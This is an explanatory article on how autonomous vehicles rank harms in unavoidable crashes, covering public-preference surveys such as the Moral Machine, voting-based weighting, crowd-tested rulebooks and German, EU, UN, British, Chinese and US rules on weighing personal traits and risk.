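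Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Indonesia, and stronger in the Southern cluster, which is mostly Latin American. Participants from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers. A manufacturer that copied these preferences would have to decide whether its cars should rank options differently after crossing a border.

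The visitors chose to take part, and the team warns policymakers not to treat the results as final. In the dilemmas, the car also knows who everyone is, and the group it hits will certainly die. The answers can show how people rank deaths, but not how they would compare a small chance of killing a cyclist with a large chance of bruising a child.

### When equal treatment is an option

Visitors could not say that the car should ignore a person's sex. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) gave about half of their 2,352 American and British participants a similar forced choice. The rest had a third option, which was to treat the people at risk equally. In the forced choice, 87.7% chose to save women over men, but 97.9% of those offered the third option chose equal treatment.

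Bigman and Gray assigned people to the two versions at random, so both groups should hold similar views. If they do, at least 85% of people would give both answers. These answers are consistent, because someone can believe that sex should not count and still lean one way when the options are otherwise the same. A forced choice shows how many people lean each way, but not how strongly they lean or whether they want a car to act on that preference.

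Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, object to the wording because the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. Bigman and Gray had already tested a more neutral version, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment was 92.6% for sex and 84.7% for status. But on half of the questions it was 16 to 27 points lower than with the original wording, and 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

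The Moral Machine had also given visitors a way to favour equal treatment. After their 13 choices, they could adjust a slider for each factor, with equal treatment at the midpoint, and 585,531 visitors moved at least one. The midpoint was the most common answer for sex, fitness and status, but not for age, species, number of lives or lawfulness. Each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's preference based on their earlier choices, and this starting position may have pulled the answers towards those choices.

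On social status, visitors favoured high-status characters when they clicked but equality when they used the sliders, so forced choices can pick up biases that people reject when asked directly. The evidence on age is mixed. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted children and elderly people treated equally, whereas the slider users favoured the young. Some official codes bar any use of personal traits, so the question doesn't arise.

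### Sharing risk in ordinary traffic

*Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk* (Krügel and Uhl, 2022) reports three online studies that replaced certain deaths with risks. Participants wanted a car to balance the chance of an accident against its severity rather than simply minimise the chance, even when the scenario involved only small risks. Krügel and Uhl put similar questions to almost 11,000 people in eight countries for *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (2025), and found very similar preferences across cultures. The Moral Machine's clusters may therefore exaggerate how much countries would disagree about ordinary driving.

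In a representative German survey, 1,807 people used a slider to place a self-driving car between two other vehicles. The middle position minimised the total chance of a collision. On average, people moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers, and did so about as much when they imagined riding in the self-driving car themselves.

Someone might accept more crashes if fewer people would die. Suppose an empty self-driving car is passing between a car with five people on its left and a car with one person on its right, and any crash kills everyone in the car it hits. If it drives midway between them, its chance of hitting each car is one in a million, which gives two crashes and six deaths per million passes. If it moves right, the chance falls to 0.6 in a million for the car on the left and rises to 1.7 in a million for the car on the right. This gives 2.3 crashes per million passes,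 but only 4.7 deaths.

Choices like these are closer to what a planner needs, because they show the rate at which people trade the probability of a crash against the number of victims. But the German survey also described every collision as fatal, so its results can't show how many broken wrists people would consider as bad as a death. The extra risk that some participants accepted for themselves was also hypothetical.

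### From votes to weights

A set of answers doesn't yet rank the options in a new emergency. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, propose four steps:

1. Ask many people to compare pairs of outcomes. The team used 18.25 million comparisons by 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors.
2. Learn a model of each person's preferences from their answers.
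3. Combine these into one model of society's preferences.
4. In an emergency, use that model to predict how people would rank the available options, and apply a voting rule.

The car would take the last step only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle the matter.

In the version that the team built, each outcome has an average utility μ, which is a weighted sum of features such as the number and ages of the victims. Random variation is added to it, so the model prefers outcome a to outcome b with probability

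P(a over b) = Φ(μₐ − μ_b),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are equal, the probability is 50%. If μₐ is higher by 1, it is 84%.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the option with the highest μ wins, or ties for first place, under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for moving up in people's rankings. Voting rules often disagree, but the choice among these rules hardly matters here. The car can therefore calculate μ for each option and choose the highest instead of simulating an election, which makes the method a weighted sum with weights learned from the public.

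The theorem applies to the combined model, which the team builds by averaging the individual voters' weights. This model's choice can differ from the one that would win a vote. Suppose two voters favour option A by 1 unit of utility and a third favours B by 3. The average favours B by a third of a unit, so the car chooses B. But the first two voters would each pick A 84% of the time and the third almost never would, so A would get about 56% of the votes. Unlike a simple majority vote, averaging gives more influence to people with strong or very consistent preferences.

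Noothigattu and colleagues also warn against treating the percentage of people's choices that favour an option as a measure of its value. If people prefer to save a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, that does not mean the young patient's life is worth nine times as much.

Engineers at Motional, where much of the work on rulebooks took place, used people's judgements to test a rulebook instead of to set weights. For *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021), Helou and colleagues showed annotators pairs of trajectories through 92 traffic scenarios and asked which they preferred. They scored every trajectory on 14 driving rules, then compared models trained on the annotators' choices, such as decision trees, with a rulebook written without that data. The scores were enough to predict the choices accurately, and the team concluded that the rulebook was easy to interpret without giving up too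 much accuracy. The annotators' choices also pointed to possible new rules.

This use of a crowd is easier to defend, because engineers can examine each disagreement and decide whether the rulebook or the crowd is wrong. It works best in everyday traffic, where annotators have experience to draw on. Their agreement about how to pass a parked van is little help in deciding whom a car should hit in an emergency.

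### Two raters and 200 collisions

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) train a program on people's preferences. When braking cannot prevent a collision, the program takes over and either keeps the car on course or steers it left or right. The team wrote 200 scenarios and used 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each scenario consists of 40 numbers, including the car's speed and the number of pedestrians in each direction.

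Written rules set a utilitarian and a "Kantian" correct answer for each scenario. The utilitarian answer was to take the action that hit the fewest pedestrians, and the "Kantian" answer was always to stay on course. Separately, raters compared pairs of outcomes and said which was more ethical. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and its score made up 70% of the reward in training, with a fixed safety reward making up the rest.

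Under the Kantian scheme, the program learned to stay on course every time. Mbrice and colleagues rightly treat this only as a check that the training works, since a program could get every answer right without using any information about the scenario. The scheme is also a simpler version of Kant's ethics than, for example, the one in the HERA software, which tests whether a plan depends on the person it affects.

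Under the utilitarian scheme, the program gave the correct answer in 42.5% of the test scenarios. When the team removed the raters' preferences from the training, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters preferred self-sacrifice to saving the most lives, and that the program learned this preference. They suggest that human feedback teaches machines the ethics people practise rather than the ethics philosophers define.

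The experiment is far too small to support that conclusion. A score of 42.5% is 17 correct answers out of 40, which is compatible with a true rate from about 28% to 58%. That range includes both the 33% that random guessing would score and the 50% that always swerving left would score over the full set. The experiment also had only two raters, both from a college population. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that the result describes this pair's preferences, and adding more scenarios would not change that.

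The program's mistakes also look more like a training fault than a moral view. It did swerve right, but never left, although left was the correct answer in half of the scenarios. A rater who admired self-sacrifice or disliked swerving would have no obvious reason to treat left and right differently. The team reports that the reward model overfitted to noise in the preferences.

The 90.3% figure does not give a fair comparison either. Each of the 40 test scenarios is worth 2.5 percentage points, so no program could score 90.3% on them, and the figure appears to come from the training curve. A better test of the conclusion would be to ask many raters to compare self-sacrifice with an option that costs fewer lives, and count their answers directly.

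### Passing a cyclist across a double line

Specialists may have more useful views on everyday rule-breaking than the public has on invented crashes. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles about a self-driving car behind a cyclist who was riding at half its speed. Double yellow lines prohibited crossing, but the opposite lane was empty and the passenger had a meeting to get to.

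Only one of the 18 experts, a specialist in the law, said that the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several said that it should overtake, partly because following closely for a long time can make the cyclist anxious and frustrate other drivers. They put safety first and accepted breaking traffic law if safety was maintained. The other experts did not all recommend overtaking. The questions were mainly about what would happen and why, and some experts only predicted that a human driver would take over.

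A linked study turns such reasons into numbers. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, score each trajectory from three points of view: a policymaker who wants the car to obey the lane markings, a driver who wants to save time, and a cyclist who wants space and does not want a car close behind for long. The score is

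S = B × (w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃),

where each F is one person's satisfaction, averaged over the trajectory, and each w is that person's weight. B is a "balance" factor that falls as the weights become less equal, and reaches zero if anyone has no weight.

Suryana and colleagues compared staying behind with overtaking at a small, medium or large gap. With equal weights, overtaking with the small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Small changes in the weights could change which option scored highest, and the paper does not say which weights are right. The balance factor can show that the weights are lopsided, but it doesn't affect the ranking because it multiplies every trajectory's score by the same number.

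The formulas for satisfaction matter as much as the weights. A car one metre over the line still scores 0.82 out of 1 for obeying the markings at that moment. The cyclist's score falls as the car gets closer and the longer it stays nearby, but it includes no estimate of how badly a collision would injure the cyclist. A cyclist might disagree that a close, quick pass best respects their reasons.

### Driving systems without a written ranking

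In many newer systems, engineers train a large neural network "end to end" to turn camera images directly into a path, often by having it imitate human drivers. These systems have no written list of weights to inspect. In October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, gave the example of a car that must drive through a large puddle or enter an empty oncoming lane. He argued that programmers would struggle to write down such trade-offs, and that a network can learn human values from human driving.

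This is plausible for puddles, which drivers avoid all the time. It is less convincing for crashes, because recordings of normal driving contain few emergencies, and people in an emergency often act on reflex. A network that imitates them may learn to swerve in ways the drivers would regret.

Developers can also train a network with rewards and penalties, but then they have to choose weights again. Li and Okhrin's program lost more points for hitting a pedestrian than for hitting a vehicle. NAVSIM, a public benchmark for learned planners that came out in 2024, multiplies a planner's score by 0 if it causes a collision with a person or vehicle, and by 0.5 if it hits a static object. The 2025 version kept this multiplier. The score is multiplied by 0 whether the planner kills a pedestrian at 40 mph or touches a bumper at 2 mph, so a network trained only on this score would score no higher for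 braking once such a collision was certain.

Developers can instead account for severity during testing, as Waymo does when it applies injury functions to simulated crashes. Such a test can detect a network that causes too many serious injuries, but a test that measures only their total number would miss a network that moved risk from passengers to cyclists.

Company documents contain little about such choices. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) cites a review that found no mention of trolley problems in manufacturers' reports, though several companies discussed difficult "edge cases". Nuro, which makes delivery vehicles, stated that a vehicle without passengers could put the safety of people ahead of its contents, a ranking few people would dispute.

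Outsiders can still estimate a network's hidden priorities from its behaviour. Suryana and colleagues suggest using their score in reverse, to find the weights under which a chosen trajectory would have ranked first. Many sets of weights usually fit a single choice, but thousands of simulated scenes could narrow them down. A regulator could add passengers to an oncoming car, for instance, and measure how much closer the network then drives to a cyclist. If no set of weights fits the results, the network may be inconsistent or responding to something the regulator's formula leaves out.

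### Whether preference can justify a ranking

Even a perfect survey would show only what people prefer. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that researchers who judge software by how closely it matches survey answers are using those answers as a proxy for moral facts. Bigman and Gray imagine a version of the Moral Machine that forces people to choose between black and white pedestrians. The results might reveal a racial bias, but that would not mean people wanted racist cars. Kim and colleagues add that leaving race out is itself an ethical choice, so the resulting values neither describe the culture accurately nor are grounded in ethics.

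Noothigattu and colleagues reply that philosophers have not agreed on the right principles, so an approximation that society accepts is the best available guide. They also cite a suggestion that combining many people's views cancels out individual moral mistakes. Combining views can cancel mistakes that point in different directions, but it does not remove a bias that most people share, such as the Moral Machine visitors' preference for high-status characters.

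A stronger reply is based on legitimacy. Self-driving cars impose risks on people who never agreed to them, so those people should have a say in how the cars distribute risk, even if the majority is wrong. For a similar reason, people accept election results they think are mistaken. But this argument does not entitle a majority to whatever it wants. For example, drivers could outvote cyclists and push most of the risk onto them.

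In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study voting methods that guard against this. They give three reasons for society to reject an option: too few people accept it, it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option exists. To protect minorities, they let a group block an option if its members all disapprove of that option and all prefer a large enough share of the alternatives to it, with a smaller share required for larger groups.

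Suppose 100 people, 30 of them cyclists, consider ten policies for dividing risk on the road. The cyclists can block a policy if they all disapprove of it and all prefer the same eight or more of the ten policies to it. The threshold is eight because the preferred policies must make up more than 70% of the ten, and 70% is the share of people who aren't cyclists. The cyclists can block the policy even if the other 70 people approve of it, whereas a simple majority rule would let it through.

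This protects only people who take part. Children are among the pedestrians a car might hit, but they can't vote, and the Moral Machine's visitors were people with internet access and an interest in the subject. The method also leaves the final choice to someone else, because it produces a set of acceptable policies. That set may be empty if the group also requires broad support. A legislature could then draft another policy, but a car in an emergency has to choose from the options it has.

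## What laws and official codes let a machine weigh

Lawmakers have already ruled out some of the rankings that designers or voters might favour. Germany acted first, in 2016, when its transport minister appointed fourteen people, including lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car executives and a bishop, to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, published 20 advisory rules, which do not bind manufacturers.

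### The German ethics code

Rule 7 is a strict priority order. If a hazard is unavoidable, the car must accept damage to animals or property when this prevents injury to a person. A planner that used the U.S. Department of Transportation's dollar values would break this rule, because those values can rank property damage above a minor injury.

The commission knew that this order could still lead to people being hurt, because property damage can harm them later, for example if a road tanker spills oil or a city loses its power grid. It kept the rule because engineers can already implement it and it should reduce harm in most cases. Within the lower tier, the commission put "highly developed animals" above simple, calculable property damage, so a car would put sparing a cat like KitKat ahead of avoiding a dented bumper.

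Rule 9 covers choices between people:

- The car may not distinguish people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- It may not offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- People who help to create a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who do not.

The ban on offsetting victims seems to contradict the permission to reduce injuries. The commission answers that when engineers write the program, nobody knows who the victims will be. If the program lowers every road user's risk equally, it is at that point in everyone's interest, including the people it later harms, just as compulsory vaccination is in the interest of the few who suffer side effects. Such programming could therefore respect the constitutional guarantee of human dignity.

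But the commission refused to conclude that a car may kill one person to save several. It followed a 2006 judgment by Germany's Constitutional Court, which struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state may not treat innocent people merely as a means to save others.

The commission did not settle one case, in which several people are already in imminent danger. Choosing the course that would kill the fewest people seemed reasonable, but the members could not reach a consensus and asked for more research.

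What the commission's condition allows depends on the word "equally". Suppose a program that minimises injuries cuts a pedestrian's yearly risk of death from 10 in a million to 8, and a passenger's from 10 to 5. If "equally" means by the same amount, the condition rules this program out. If it is enough that everyone gains, the program passes. Hardly any real program would lower everyone's risk by the same amount, so the strict reading would permit almost none.

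The code also gives no clear answer in the emergency with the pedestrian, the van and the pavement. The expected number of people hit is 0.8 if the car brakes, 0.4 if it crosses the line and 1 if it mounts the pavement. Rule 9 counts against mounting the pavement, because the people standing there did nothing to create the danger. The aim of reducing injuries favours crossing the line, but that moves danger from the pedestrian to a van driver who was safe until then, which looks like offsetting. Rule 8 accepts that engineers cannot program decisions in real dilemmas in a way that is "ethically unquestionable", though they still have to program some response.

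### What Germany made law

The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the federal government's bill on autonomous driving, became law that July. It requires every such vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

1. Its purpose is to avoid and reduce harm.
2. If it cannot avoid harming one legal interest or another, it takes their importance into account and gives human life the highest priority.
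3. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it gives no further weight to personal characteristics.

The government's notes to the bill give age, sex, and physical or mental constitution as examples of these characteristics. The three conditions omit the commission's ban on offsetting victims against one another, its cautious permission to reduce the number of injuries, and its protection for uninvolved people. According to the notes, the law sets only a framework because rules for individual dilemmas would always have gaps.

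The statute is also less definite about injuries than the commission, which put any personal injury above property. The statute names only human life as a priority, so a planner has to judge from the "importance" of each interest whether preventing a sprained wrist matters more than preventing a house fire.

The statute is stricter about breaking traffic rules. If a vehicle can continue only by breaking one, it must put itself into a "minimal-risk condition", which usually means stopping somewhere safe. It then proposes a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who can approve it remotely. The notes give the example of a traffic light stuck on red. The vehicle must refuse any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people.

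A car behind a parked van on a road with a solid line would therefore stop and request a person's approval to cross the line, whereas a rulebook might let it cross without approval. This keeps a person responsible for each deliberate violation, but it can cause long delays if many cars send requests at once, as Waymo's did when San Francisco's traffic signals failed. The notes exclude sudden disturbances while the car is moving, so in an emergency like the one with the van, the car must still act alone, using the ranking in its software.

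The manufacturer must carry out a risk assessment, show the authorities how it did so, and make a binding declaration that the vehicle meets the technical conditions, including the three above. The vehicle's keeper must store data from accidents, near misses and unplanned swerves. The required data include position, speed, acceleration and the software version, but not the options that the planner scored and rejected. An investigator could therefore establish that the car swerved without knowing which options it had ranked lower.

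### The EU regulation

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles throughout the EU, and it is binding. Its performance requirements, which EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, carries in full, include four that bear on ranking:

- The system must give the highest priority to protecting human life.
- If a risk to one human life or another is unavoidable, it "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans".
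- It must not subordinate the lives of people outside the vehicle to the lives of those inside.
- Its strategy for avoiding or mitigating collisions should take the vulnerability of road users into account.

Regulators cannot mean the first requirement to take strict priority however small the risk, because the same list also requires the car to avoid disrupting traffic.

On a plain reading, the regulation and the German code treat the main kinds of ranking as follows:

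| Ranking | Fits the EU regulation? | Fits the German ethics code? |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest total harm, everyone weighted equally | Yes | Unclear, because of the ban on offsetting |
| Maximin | Yes | Not if it moves danger to uninvolved people |
| People outside the car first | Yes | Unclear, because passengers have no duty to sacrifice themselves |
| Passengers first | No | Not if it sacrifices uninvolved people |
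| Young people first | No | No |
| Injury and property on one dollar scale | Not if property can outweigh a risk of death | No |

The EU regulation therefore leaves a manufacturer a wide choice. A planner that picks the smallest total and one that uses maximin would send the car towards different people in the same emergency, and both could win approval. The wording on people outside the vehicle excludes the "selfish" planner that Geisslinger and colleagues tested, but it would allow a car that always sacrificed its passengers.

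Approval authorities have had little help in applying these requirements. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) goes through the regulation for the European Commission's research service. Its entry for the part on emergencies, which contains the wording on personal characteristics, is "No guidance included in this document as regards this paragraph."

Laws and official codes give more guidance on overall safety. The manufacturer must define its own acceptance criteria and show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. A footnote in the regulation suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible criterion. A fleet that drives 100 million hours a year could then cause about ten deaths a year and still meet it. The criterion would count pedestrian and passenger deaths equally.

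The vehicle must also record when an emergency manoeuvre starts and ends, when it detects a collision, and when it deliberately crosses a lane line shortly before a collision. Each entry includes the reason "as appropriate". As in Germany, the vehicle does not have to record the options it rejected.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026. The original scheme capped registrations at 1,500 vehicles per type per year. The amendment prepares to lift that cap, starting with cars that park themselves, but keeps the wording on unavoidable risk.

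### The UN, Britain, China and the United States

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted rules for fully driverless systems, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls the first international regulation for such systems. The rules have two versions because countries control vehicles differently. Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. A parallel global technical regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

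Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The global version binds a country only once that country writes it into its own law.

Both versions rely on a *safety case*, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) confirm that the drafters put more weight on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring after launch than on pass-or-fail tests. A manufacturer would presumably have to defend its ranking of emergency manoeuvres in the safety case, which would give the authorities a written record, though two companies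 could defend opposite rankings.

The same reports show that the status of animals is undecided. In May 2026 an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as "other road users". The draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as pedestrian and cyclist behaviour, but some experts asked whether the change would require cars to respond to insects. The group agreed to look at the proposal again in July.

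Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is binding, but it leaves the detail to a statement of safety principles that ministers must write. The principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard sets an overall level of safety but does not rank harms. Deriving a ranking from it would be hard, because careful drivers rarely have to choose which person to hit, and those who do tend to react by reflex. The government called for evidence on the principles in 2025 and planned to bring the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

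In July 2025, China's science ministry published non-binding ethics guidelines that ask developers of driving automation to put people's safety first. A draft amendment to the road traffic law, which legislators took up in August 2026, would have more force. *Who's Liable When a Self-Driving Car Breaks the Law?* (Dans, 2026) reports that the amendment would hold the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations by a car that was driving itself, unless the company could prove that the system was not the cause. Police could request the vehicle's data after a crash.

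Rules about who pays can affect how a car ranks its options, even if they don't specify a ranking. If a manufacturer were penalized whenever its car crossed a solid line, but not when the car stayed in lane and hit a pedestrian who had stepped out, the manufacturer would have a financial reason to rank lane keeping too high. The law can prevent this by excusing violations that protect people.

The rules California adopted in 2018 for putting driverless cars into service required manufacturers to certify that their vehicles obey the traffic code except where breaking it is necessary for the safety of passengers or other road users. This puts safety above traffic law but does not rank one person's safety against another's. A car could break a rule to swerve round a child, but not to save a passenger time behind a slow cyclist. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send manufacturers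 a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

American federal standards mainly cover equipment such as brakes and lights, and they do not rank harms. In 2016, NHTSA's first policy on automated vehicles invited manufacturers to explain how their software resolved ethical conflicts. The policy was voluntary, and its replacement a year later dropped the subject. The agency now relies largely on crash reports, investigations and recalls, which can expose a bad ranking only after cars are on the road.

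### Age, body size and vehicle type

The EU's ban on weighing personal characteristics can conflict with its instruction to consider vulnerability. Age, for example, is a personal characteristic that also predicts injury, as in Monfort and Mueller's formula.

One way to reconcile the two is to read "weighting" narrowly, so that the ban stops a planner from giving a young life more weight than an old one but lets it use age to predict how badly each person would be hurt. The arguments for this reading are that predicting injury is different from judging a person's worth, and that a planner can hardly take vulnerability into account without considering frailty.

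The broader reading bans any use of age that changes who gets hit. It fits the German texts better, since they list "physical constitution" among the forbidden grounds, and frailty is part of a person's constitution. It also matches how a victim would see it, since a 42-year-old whom the car hits because the other pedestrian was 72 has been harmed because of age, whatever the calculation is called. The EU's guidance doesn't settle which reading is right, so manufacturers are safer keeping age and sex out of the planner.

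That still leaves features that predict injury without being on the German list:

- **Road-user type.** A pedestrian has no steel shell and a driver does. Using this difference is the most natural way to consider vulnerability, and nobody is a pedestrian by nature.
- **Vehicle type.** People in a heavier car fare better in a collision, so a planner that uses mass will tend to hit the heavier of two cars. Mass belongs to the car, so the ban on personal characteristics does not cover it. But the rule puts people at more risk for having bought a more protective vehicle, much as hitting the motorcyclist with the helmet would.
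- **Body size.** Waymo's published injury function for pedestrians uses height relative to the bumper. Height is a physical feature of a person, so the German wording probably covers it. The EU wording is less clear.

Body size is the hardest of these because it can stand in for a forbidden trait. Suppose a planner doubles the severity score for anyone shorter than 1.4 metres. Nearly everyone who gets the higher score is a child, even though the planner never estimates age. A formula that raises the score gradually as height falls would give women a higher average score than men.

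Even a road user's type can overlap with a forbidden trait, as it does for wheelchair users. The EU regulation lists them, alongside cyclists and pedestrians, among the road users that a vehicle must detect. A planner that treats wheelchair users as especially vulnerable follows the instruction on vulnerability, but it also gives weight to a physical disability, which the German code forbids.

The ban applies only when a risk to human life is unavoidable. A car may still slow down near a school or leave more room for someone walking with a stick, because this protects one person without exposing another to a risk of death. Whether the ban applies is clear in a crash but much less clear in ordinary traffic, where giving a child more room can mean giving an oncoming motorcyclist less.

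### Equal treatment with unequal results

Ignoring personal traits such as age does not make the results equal. Suppose a car can take either a 50% chance of hitting a 72-year-old at 20 mph or a 60% chance of hitting a 42-year-old at the same speed. Monfort and Mueller's formula gives the 42-year-old a 19% risk of serious injury if hit. A planner that ignores age applies that figure to both people, scores the options at 0.095 and 0.114, and steers towards the 72-year-old. But the 72-year-old's actual risk is 36%, which raises that option's score to 0.18, so the planner has chosen the option more likely to cause serious injury.

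A planner that used age would reduce injuries to older people, but younger people would get hit more often. It would come closer to equalising the chance of being hurt, while a planner that ignored age would equalise the chance of being hit. Either could count as equal treatment, so an official code that requires only equal treatment doesn't determine which planner to use.

Advisory bodies have paid more attention to results. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, cite a 2020 report for the European Commission which recommends that no category of road user should face more harm than before, even if total harm falls. The report also recommends that automated vehicles change their behaviour to reduce existing inequalities in risk. The Law Commission, which advises the British government on legal reform, recommended in 2022 that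 automated vehicles should not transfer risk to vulnerable groups. Koopman and Widen apply this idea to older people, children, people with disabilities and people with darker skin, among others.

These recommendations are compatible with a ban on using personal traits if each applies at a different stage. The planner makes driving decisions without using age or sex, and the developer uses them afterwards to check who is getting hurt. If older pedestrians are worse off, the developer can lower speeds or leave more room around all pedestrians, which helps the older ones most without treating anyone differently.

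Such a check needs a lot of data. At one death per 10 million hours, ten deaths a year would be far too few to compare age groups, so developers would have to count injuries and near misses too. Someone would also have to record the age and sex of the people involved, which a car's log does not contain.

The injury data can be skewed before a planner uses them. Crash laboratories have long tested seats for whiplash with BioRID, a dummy the size of an average man. In recent tests reported by GlobalAutoRegs, EvaRID, a dummy modelled on a woman, generally scored higher than BioRID on a standard measure of neck injury in the same seats. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, expects to decide by early 2027 whether to use EvaRID from 2029. The UN's working group on crash protection has "equitable occupant protection" on its agenda for 7 to 11 December 2026, according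 to GlobalAutoRegs.

This work is about seats, but the same gap would distort a planner's severity scores. If the planner's figures for rear-end collisions came only from the male dummy, it would underrate the harm of braking hard in front of another car whenever women were on board. Designers can correct this without the car detecting who is in which seat, by basing one injury-risk curve on men and women in the proportions in which they travel and applying it to everyone.
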